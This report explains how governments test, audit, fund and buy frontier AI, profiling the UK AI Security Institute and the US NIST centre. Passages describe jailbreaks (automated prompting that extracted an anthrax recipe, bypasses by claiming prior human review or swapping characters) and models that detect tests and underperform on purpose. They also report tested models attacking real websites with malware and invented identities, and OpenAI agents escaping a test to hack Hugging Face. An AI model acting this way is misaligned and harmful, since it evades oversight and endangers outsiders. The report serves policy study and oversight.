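# How governments test, audit and fund research on frontier AI, and how they use purchasing to shape AI safety

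## What governments do when they test, audit, fund and buy AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A small number of companies, called developers, train these models. Governments can regulate developers by statute, as they regulate banks and drug makers. Since 2023 they have also worked on AI safety by testing models or having auditors check the companies, paying for safety research, and setting conditions on the AI they buy. Much of this depends on developers agreeing to tests or accepting contract conditions to make a sale, although some newer laws compel them to cooperate.

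### Testing, auditing and research

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop a model from giving harmful help. An audit is an independent check of whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated standard.

The developer of Juniper, an invented model, has published a policy with two promises: a filter will screen every conversation about nerve agents, and only twelve named employees will be able to copy the model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training produces, and anyone would need them to run the model.

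Evaluators who test Juniper want to know how well it can do chemistry. They start with elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and computing time that bring out a model's full ability, because a careless test makes the model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. They might then give one group of volunteers Juniper and another group only a search engine, set both the same harmless planning task, and compare the results. The difference between the groups is the uplift, or how much the model improves people's performance over what they could do without it. When an outside body does all this before the developer releases the model, it is usually called pre-deployment testing.

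An auditor instead checks whether the developer kept its promises, for example by finding out whether the filter ran on every conversation, or who copied the parameters and when. This takes logs, records and interviews, and very little chemistry. An evaluation and an audit can reach different conclusions. Juniper may be too weak to help a would-be poisoner even though its developer left the filter off for six weeks. In that case the evaluation would show little danger, but the audit would show a broken promise. Or the developer may pass the audit with promises that were too thin for a model this strong, because an audit only measures compliance with the standard it uses.

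A government might fund a university team to work out how to detect a model that deliberately does badly on tests. This research does not assess Juniper itself, but if the method works, evaluators can use it on every model next year.

The meanings of "evaluation" and "verification" vary somewhat between sources. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for anything that measures the properties of a model or the organisation operating it, and "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true. Their frontier AI audit includes both and requires deep access to non-public information. They also grade audits on four levels of assurance, from lower levels where the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides to a highest level where the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current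 practice at level one and judge levels three and four not yet feasible, so they want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research into making AI systems auditable.

### What a tester may see

The least access a tester can have is the public interface, the product everyone uses after release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list problems with testing this way. The product's guardrails can hide what the model can do, query limits can leave too few answers for sound statistics, and testers discover any danger only after the public has the model.

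Testers avoid much of that problem when they get early access to a model with reduced safeguards. They learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses a request, so a developer may switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to decline harmful requests. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, developers frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to the US testing centre at NIST, the federal standards agency.

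This is still black-box access, where the tester types something in and reads what comes out. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and alter the model's internal workings. Grey-box access falls between the two. For example, the tester might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or train the model further on data they choose. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for giving auditors more than black-box access. Further training can bring out dormant harmful abilities, and seeing the internals lets a tester search for weaknesses automatically. But more access also brings security risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that even next-word probabilities can help someone reconstruct parts of a model's design.

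Internal documents and contact with staff give testers and auditors a different kind of knowledge. Useful documents include descriptions of the training data, the settings of the deployed product, the company's own test results and the details of its safeguards. Staff can explain in an afternoon an odd result that might otherwise take a tester days to work out, and auditors can use interviews with them as evidence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case of generous access. The company gave the two governments' testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, the architecture of its safeguards, its known vulnerabilities, its detailed content rules and live scores from its filters. In critical phases the two sides spoke daily. Anthropic did this voluntarily and could presumably have given less.

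Evaluators lack time more than anything else. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, and the research group Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can find obvious faults, but they mostly reuse existing tests and seldom have time to build new ones or repeat those that failed.

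### Why a government, and why not

The economic argument for a public role is that much of the harm from AI would fall on third parties, such as patients whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack. Unlike customers, they can't avoid a model's risks by choosing not to use it. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that outsiders live with the results of these systems but have little ability to examine or contest them.

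Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, made a second argument for government testing in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework" while they competed to build the best models quickest. In the same speech, he announced the institute that became AISI. He offered testing largely in place of legislation, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood.

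Neither argument strictly requires a government, because a private firm with enough access and no stake in the result could also test the models. The argument about secrets does require one. Sunak claimed that only governments can properly assess national security risks. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, since a company cannot lawfully assemble the classified knowledge it would need to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous.

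Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company and the US National Nuclear Security Administration got round this. Agency staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of warning signs, classified at a level that let them share it with Anthropic, and the company turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless. On several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. It did less well on real conversations, wrongly flagging people who were discussing current events during a period of news about the Middle East. The figures are Anthropic's own, but the arrangement shows officials contributing something the company could not have bought elsewhere.

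Some critics object that governments are not good at this work. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found expertise concentrated in a handful of companies, with government "playing catch-up". Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the US centre in 2023, recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the original team was excellent but had "neither the funding nor the access" to work alongside the developers. Brundage and colleagues also credit the British and American testers with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release, so the objection seems to be more about how much governments can do than about whether they can do it.

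Capture by industry is harder to answer. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic processes, and have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones that make military adoption easier. Taylor's worry is narrower. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a testing body that the developers would fund, and Taylor objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions being measured. Yet Taylor also wants government engineers embedded with the developers' teams, which would give testers the access they lack but bring them closer to the people they test. To guard against that, Taylor wants testing methods published so that others can check the work. This would help, but not with tests that rely on classified knowledge.

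Even people who want more testing raise the objection about delay. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations tie up a developer's staff and may hold back a release. A model can also change a good deal in 20 business days, so the version that evaluators tested may differ from the one that the developer ships.

Political misuse is another risk. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the White House had asked officials of the US centre, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House might politicise decisions on matters such as bioweapons, and that findings might be softened to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do such work. Others thought closer ties to the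 president might bring the centre prominence and money. Secrecy makes the fear of misuse hard to check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had not published the testing framework it completed in August. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do the work while the state sets minimum standards, accredits the auditors and punishes negligent ones. This would also keep any single institution from holding all the power over AI oversight. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess models, including METR and Apollo, so they have a stake in the proposal. The US Congress also faces a choice over who does the work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. The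 SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations.

### How a public purchase works

Procurement is the process by which a public body chooses suppliers, signs contracts and enforces them. The details differ between countries, but the order of steps is much the same. An agency first defines what it needs, such as a tool that searches and summarises case files. It then publishes a solicitation, which invites bids and sets the rules for judging them. Suppliers, which may be model developers or resellers, submit bids. The agency compares them and awards a contract, which specifies what the winner must deliver and how it must behave.

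The company that wins the contract often did not train the model. If a software firm sells the agency a search tool that runs on Juniper, the agency has a contract with the firm but not with Juniper's developer. Flow-down clauses address this gap by requiring the main contractor to include the same duty in its subcontracts. After delivery, the agency monitors performance, which for AI ought to include checking again when the developer updates the model. If the supplier breaks the terms, the agency can demand a remedy or end the contract, and many public contracts let the agency end them even without a breach.

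A safety condition can enter this process at three points.

Buyers check eligibility before they compare bids, so a supplier without the required certificate or test result is excluded whatever its price. Taylor cites the US validation scheme for cryptographic modules, which NIST has run since 1995, and credits it with building the market for trustworthy modules. Such a rule works only if there is a certificate to require, and for AI there may be none. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, noted that the independent laboratories and certification that buyers rely on for other risky goods did not yet exist for AI.

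Scoring is less strict, because a supplier can make up for a poor safety score with a better price or performance. Suppose the agency awards up to 50 points for price, 35 for performance and 15 for safety. The firm selling Juniper gets 45, 33 and 0, a total of 78. It beats a more careful rival that gets 35, 25 and the full 15, a total of 75.

Contract terms bind only the winning bidder, but they still apply after the sale. They can require the supplier to report incidents, let auditors in or keep a safeguard running. They have little effect if nobody at the agency has the time or skill to check compliance.

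Taylor considers federal purchasing the fastest tool available and wants agencies to require evidence with each delivered system showing which constraints were checked, by what method, and how uncertain the results are. Brundage and colleagues also want audit requirements in procurement, with the strictest for fields such as health and defence. A buyer's influence depends on its size. Royall led a team in San Antonio that ran nearly 30 pilot projects with technology suppliers and then wrote responsible-AI requirements into the city's purchases, but found that one city lacked the market power to make them work. Royall proposes cooperative purchasing, in which many governments buy through a single contract on common terms.

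### Timeline

- November 2023: at a summit in Britain, governments and developers agree to test new models before release, as reported in City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US centre, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).
- October 2024: President Biden calls on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, Axios reports.
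- February 2025: the UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI join the US testing agreements, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.
- June 2026: a US executive order provides for a classified benchmark to identify models with advanced cyber capabilities.
- August 2026: the White House completes its voluntary testing framework and does not publish it.
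- September 2026: President Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, reports Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- October 2026: US civilian agencies adopt a contract clause for buying language models.
- December 2026: the White House task force and the companies set 31 December as the deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

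## The UK AI Security Institute

The British government has gone further than most in building its own testing laboratory. AISI's staff design the tests, run them and write up the results. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times profile, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating, and Sunak recalled that the pace was "surprising even to them". That year the government set up a taskforce on frontier AI under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and the permanent institute replaced it in November.

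### A laboratory inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within a government department. It is not a regulator and cannot approve or ban a model. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though by September 2026 the minister for AI belonged to both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the speed of a private company.

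Much of that is due to hiring. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior staff have come from Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Below the senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year. According to The Star, many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call the job a "tour of duty". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts this recruitment among AISI's main successes and describes the technical staff as its most critical asset. The recruitment also means that AISI's staff and the people at the companies they test know each other well. Hogarth, now AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining AISI, before the company's value rose more than two-hundredfold.

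Raconteur, a business magazine, interprets the 2025 name change from Safety to Security as a shift in remit towards a narrower focus on security risks and away from algorithmic bias and freedom of speech. But AISI's research still extends beyond hacking and weapons to whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can keep control of them, and how they influence human opinions. Raconteur also warns buyers not to rely too heavily on AISI's work, because AISI tests a model in general rather than the specific service a hospital or bank builds on it.

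AISI publishes test results, technical papers, a Frontier AI Trends Report and software. Its best-known tool is Inspect, an open-source program for building and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes use it, including the American one. AISI also funds outside research on alignment.

### What such a body costs

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing in the national AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme.

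Another government could use these figures for a rough budget. If it hired 110 technical staff at an average of £120,000 and 60 other people at £70,000, and added 30% for pensions and employer's taxes, its wage bill would be about £23 million, a third of the total. The remaining £43 million would have to cover secure premises, outside experts, studies with human volunteers, research grants, and any computing that the national machines do not supply. The salary averages are guesses, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Paying all 110 technical staff the £145,000 maximum would add less than £4 million.

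Computing is the easiest cost to leave out of such a budget, because Britain pays for its national supercomputers separately. If £1.5 billion of computers last five years, they cost £300 million a year before electricity, so each 1% of their capacity that AISI uses is worth about £3 million a year. A country with no public supercomputers would have to rent the equivalent capacity.

The Star contrasts the £360 million that the British government has committed to AISI with the roughly $10 million that the US centre was due to receive in 2026. The British figure covers several years, so the yearly comparison is £66 million to about £7.5 million, or roughly nine to one. The UK still provides far more funding, although it has hardly any leading developers and the US has most of them.

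AISI is small compared with the developers. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a separate British biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, which pay for use of their models. That is three years of AISI's budget, although the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. The Star reported that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion. This helps explain why a public body cannot outbid developers for researchers, even though a valuation does not measure spending.

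The same Treasury announcement gave AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards. If spread evenly over three years, for example, the money would raise AISI's annual budget from £66 million to £106 million.

### One test from start to finish

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because the company feared that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

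The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A puzzle of this kind tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of actions across many machines. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute started building its own simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, because the public puzzles it had been adapting were too simple and unrealistic. The puzzles also poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use to catch intruders.

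For the main test, AISI used a range called The Last Ones, a deliberately vulnerable simulation of a company network split into four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. As elicitation, the evaluators gave the model a foothold in the network, explicit instructions to attack, and a budget of 100 million tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number is a measure of how much computing an attempt uses. The score is the number of steps completed, so an attempt that stalls halfway still produces a useful result.

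AISI ran Mythos ten times. The model completed the whole attack in three of those runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. No earlier model had completed the attack.

| Model | Date | Token budget | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | none |
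| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is a better guide to progress than the count of complete attacks. But an attacker needs to succeed only once. If the true rate is 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one full takeover of a network like this one.

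The range has no defenders, lacks security tools that companies often have, and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say for sure whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them. Ghanem had identified missing defences as a weakness of the older puzzles in early 2025, and AISI's main range still lacked them fourteen months later. The institute plans to add active monitoring and incident response, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

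A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and did not complete the attack, so the failure shows little about Mythos's ability to attack industrial equipment.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that AISI and the US centre have since run The Last Ones together on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. At this sample size, one in ten and three in ten are too close to establish which model is the better attacker. The result matters more because Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model and nobody can recall it.

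### The price of a realistic test

The table has two rows for Claude Opus 4.6 because the token budget changes the result. The model averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million on the same range, a gain of roughly 60%. If a safety rule failed models that averaged more than 12 steps, Opus 4.6 would pass with the smaller budget and fail with the larger one.

AISI's researchers found this pattern across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, which means each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps, and they saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens. If the trend for Opus 4.6 continued, it would reach about 22 steps with a billion tokens, the average that Mythos reached with 100 million. AISI didn't test budgets that large, and the trend has to flatten somewhere before 32 steps.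 Still, spending more to run an older model may close much of the gap with a newer one. Buying extra tokens also takes no technical skill, so an amateur with money gets the same gain as an expert.

In July 2026 AISI turned this into a general warning. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI advised people to always read an estimate of a model's cyber risk together with the computing budget behind it. Tests with small computing budgets could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model and so distort decisions about whether to release it. AISI added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

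The cost of testing depends on the price of tokens, which varies widely. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, one attempt using 100 million tokens costs $500. Running 30 such tests ten times each would cost AISI $150,000 per model, which it can easily afford. With a billion tokens per attempt, the same programme would cost $1.5 million per model. Testing 20 models a year would then cost $30 million, or about £22 million, which is a third of AISI's present budget.

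A tester therefore has to set a spending limit, and the most defensible one is probably what a plausible attacker would spend. Even $500 or $5,000 is a small expense for a criminal gang that hopes to extort millions from a company. If public bodies spend less on tests than attackers would spend, they will tend to report that models are safer than they are. Developers may let testers use their models for free, which would solve the money problem but let the company under test decide how large the test can be. Free access also wouldn't shorten the time that long attempts take.

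### Models that recognise a test, and models that leave it

A bigger budget does not help if a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour in response. The Star lists the question of whether models do this among AISI's research areas.

How much this weakens a result depends on the test. Suppose Juniper, the invented model from the previous section, can tell an exam from real work. In a test of behaviour, evaluators might leave it alone with a company's files to see whether it copies any of them out. If Juniper recognises the set-up and behaves well, the evaluators learn only how it acts when it knows it is being watched. In a test of ability, Juniper might do badly on purpose and get a score that is too low, but it can't fake success. Mythos showed that it could take over the simulated network by doing so three times, whatever it noticed about its surroundings. Evidence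 that a model can do something dangerous is therefore still reliable if the model spots the test, but evidence that it can't, or wouldn't, becomes weaker as models get better at spotting tests.

Evaluators can respond by making tests look more like ordinary use, or by looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. The second method needs the white-box access described earlier. The Star reports that AISI's researchers are not told how developers train and build the leading models. This makes it harder for them to judge whether a model behaved well in a test because of its training or because it recognised the test.

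More realistic tests create new risks, as AISI found in July 2026. Eastern Eye, a British weekly, reported that AISI had given models unrestricted internet access during a hacking exercise. Of 122 AI systems evaluated, 10 targeted real websites instead of the simulated ones. One wrote malicious software, contacted software owners under invented identities and tried to persuade them to install it. Another switched to Danish after working out a system administrator's nationality. None of the attempts did real harm.

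This behaviour is hard to interpret. A model told to hack something in an exercise may treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise, which would be a different fault from knowingly attacking outsiders. AISI acknowledged that it should not have allowed open internet access without closer supervision. It reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the data protection regulator, tightened its controls, and suspended further testing of Mythos. In July, AISI lacked the kind of containment it would expect of a developer, which it needs because it strips the safeguards from powerful models and directs them to attack computer systems.

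### What developers changed

According to The Star, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The profile describes a test in which four experts from the red team, the staff who play the attacker, asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax in various ways. When it refused, they used their own program to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

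AISI passes such findings to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team. He added that the companies work with AISI to strengthen their systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release.

This is good evidence that AISI finds faults and that developers work on them, but weaker evidence that the models end up safe. AISI sensibly keeps much of its research private, because publishing ways to defeat safeguards would help attackers, but this means outsiders cannot check how many of the faults stayed fixed. The red team also keeps defeating the safeguards. The time it needs would be a fairer measure of progress than whether it succeeds, and six hours of expert work is at least an obstacle to a casual user.

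AISI should not get credit for every cautious decision. Anthropic, for example, had already decided to hold back Mythos when AISI's evaluation appeared. The evaluation added a judgement from people with no commercial interest in the model, at a time when a company's claim that its product was too dangerous to release could look like advertising. Security experts widely cited AISI's findings.

### Seventeen days without early access

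All of this work depends on developers' agreement, because AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The lack of this power proved important in September 2026.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished reviewing them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to be sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The United States had by then set up a voluntary framework for its own pre-release access, so the request meant that AISI, which was used to getting models first, would get them after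 US agencies.

Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story, described the change as a sign of a softer American line on international safety work. Neither the White House nor the two companies had commented by then.

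The interruption lasted 17 days, long enough for a tester that has less than a week with a model before release to miss its chance entirely. The White House put the access in doubt with only a request, without a law or an order, and another request could do the same. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted.

### The argument over legal powers

British politicians had started to ask about this before the American request. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, sent the minister for AI a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

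In October, a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, began examining the matter. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials.

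Its first report followed on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work "invaluable" and lists ten gaps in the law around it. These include the lack of statutory power over access to models, mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If AISI had thought a new model too dangerous to release and the developer had disagreed, AISI could have told the company, ministers or the public, but the developer could still have released it.

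A right of access would have helped in September, because the White House had only made a request, and a company with a legal duty to the British government would have had a good reason to decline it. Such a right would do less against a binding American order, since the company would have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain. The committee itself notes that firms based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most advanced models. Access to British customers gives Britain some leverage over these firms, but a developer could respond by launching late in Britain, and British users would lose out.

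There is also a case for keeping testing voluntary, because cooperation as close as Anthropic's with the British and American testers in 2025 would be hard to write into a statute. A company that is required to submit its models may hand over only what the law demands and have its lawyers handle the meetings. That risk is a reason to draft a law carefully, with duties to provide documents and versions without safeguards as well as the finished model. It is a weaker argument against having any law, because goodwill did not protect AISI from a single request from Washington.

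Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to maintain Inspect as a common standard for the industry and to help set requirements for British firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, so that the national accreditation service could certify those firms. They also want it to research ways of verifying claims about AI systems and tracing what AI agents do. Much of this work could continue through another dispute with Washington, but it would not provide warning of a dangerous model before its release, which AISI was created to do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also worry about overstretching its technical staff.

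Pressure on the government rose again at the end of November, when AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, described the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

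Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and set out his response the same day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that he wants countries to agree on:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
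- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham intends to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue them in an agreement he calls the Manchester Compact. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

The second and third guardrails cover much of what the Commons committee found missing. The committee had called for legislation, but Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. The one bill in his announcement, on cyber security and resilience, would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. That duty would fall on the organisations that hackers attack, so it would not give AISI access to developers' unreleased models. An international agreement could eventually provide that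 access and, if the US signed, would bind the US government as well as the companies. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

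## The US testing centre at NIST

The American counterpart of AISI is a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency better known for measurement and cryptography standards. Like AISI, it cannot block a model, and it can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. But it has far less money than AISI, and in 2026 the White House intervened repeatedly in who runs it and what it may publish.

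### Three names in three years

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute had no part in the Paris AI summit in early 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Axios had seen plans to rename it that kept the word "safety" and left its duties largely unchanged. By June "safety" had been dropped, and it had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him saying in late May that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're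 not going to regulate it".

The centre continued testing after the change. SSTI, which follows innovation policy, listed the centre's duties in 2025, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists them in almost the same words. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in foreign models, assesses the state of international competition, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The list doesn't mention whether people can keep control of AI systems, a question AISI studies.

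In autumn 2026 President Trump told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports. CAISI therefore took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and "SI" replaced "AI" in its list of duties.

The centre has had three leaders since April 2026, when the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job, but held it for only four days. SecureWorld reports that White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since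 then Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has also been the centre's acting head. ABC News mentions other departures but doesn't say how many.

### Ten million dollars a year

The name changes did not bring the centre much money. It receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. If an employee costs $200,000 a year including benefits, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. With 30 people, the centre would have $4 million left, enough to run a set of hacking tests like the one priced in the previous section, at $150,000 per model, on 26 models. These rough estimates give an idea of how tight the budget is, though developers may well let the centre use their models for free.

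OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that at least one developer sees the centre's weakness as a problem, though the request may be self-interested, since a company may want a respected tester to vouch for its models.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The legal footing may matter more than the funding, because the commerce secretary currently sets the centre's duties and can rewrite them, as Lutnick did in 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that even a budget as large as AISI's might not give the centre the authority to do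 its job.

### What the developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. The centre later renegotiated both to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is not among the five, although SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part.

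NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let the centre evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the developers. The centre can also test in classified settings, often on versions with weakened safeguards. It shares its findings with the developers. In earlier work with Anthropic, the centre found that people could get round the company's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both problems.

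By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements. NIST's figure appears to include tests both before and after release, and some of the models were still unreleased. NIST gives no breakdown, so the total could cover 40 different models or a dozen tested several times each. The total also does not measure results. SecureWorld suggests judging the centre by whether its assessments change what developers release and how they release it. This is a better measure, but outsiders cannot apply it without the findings.

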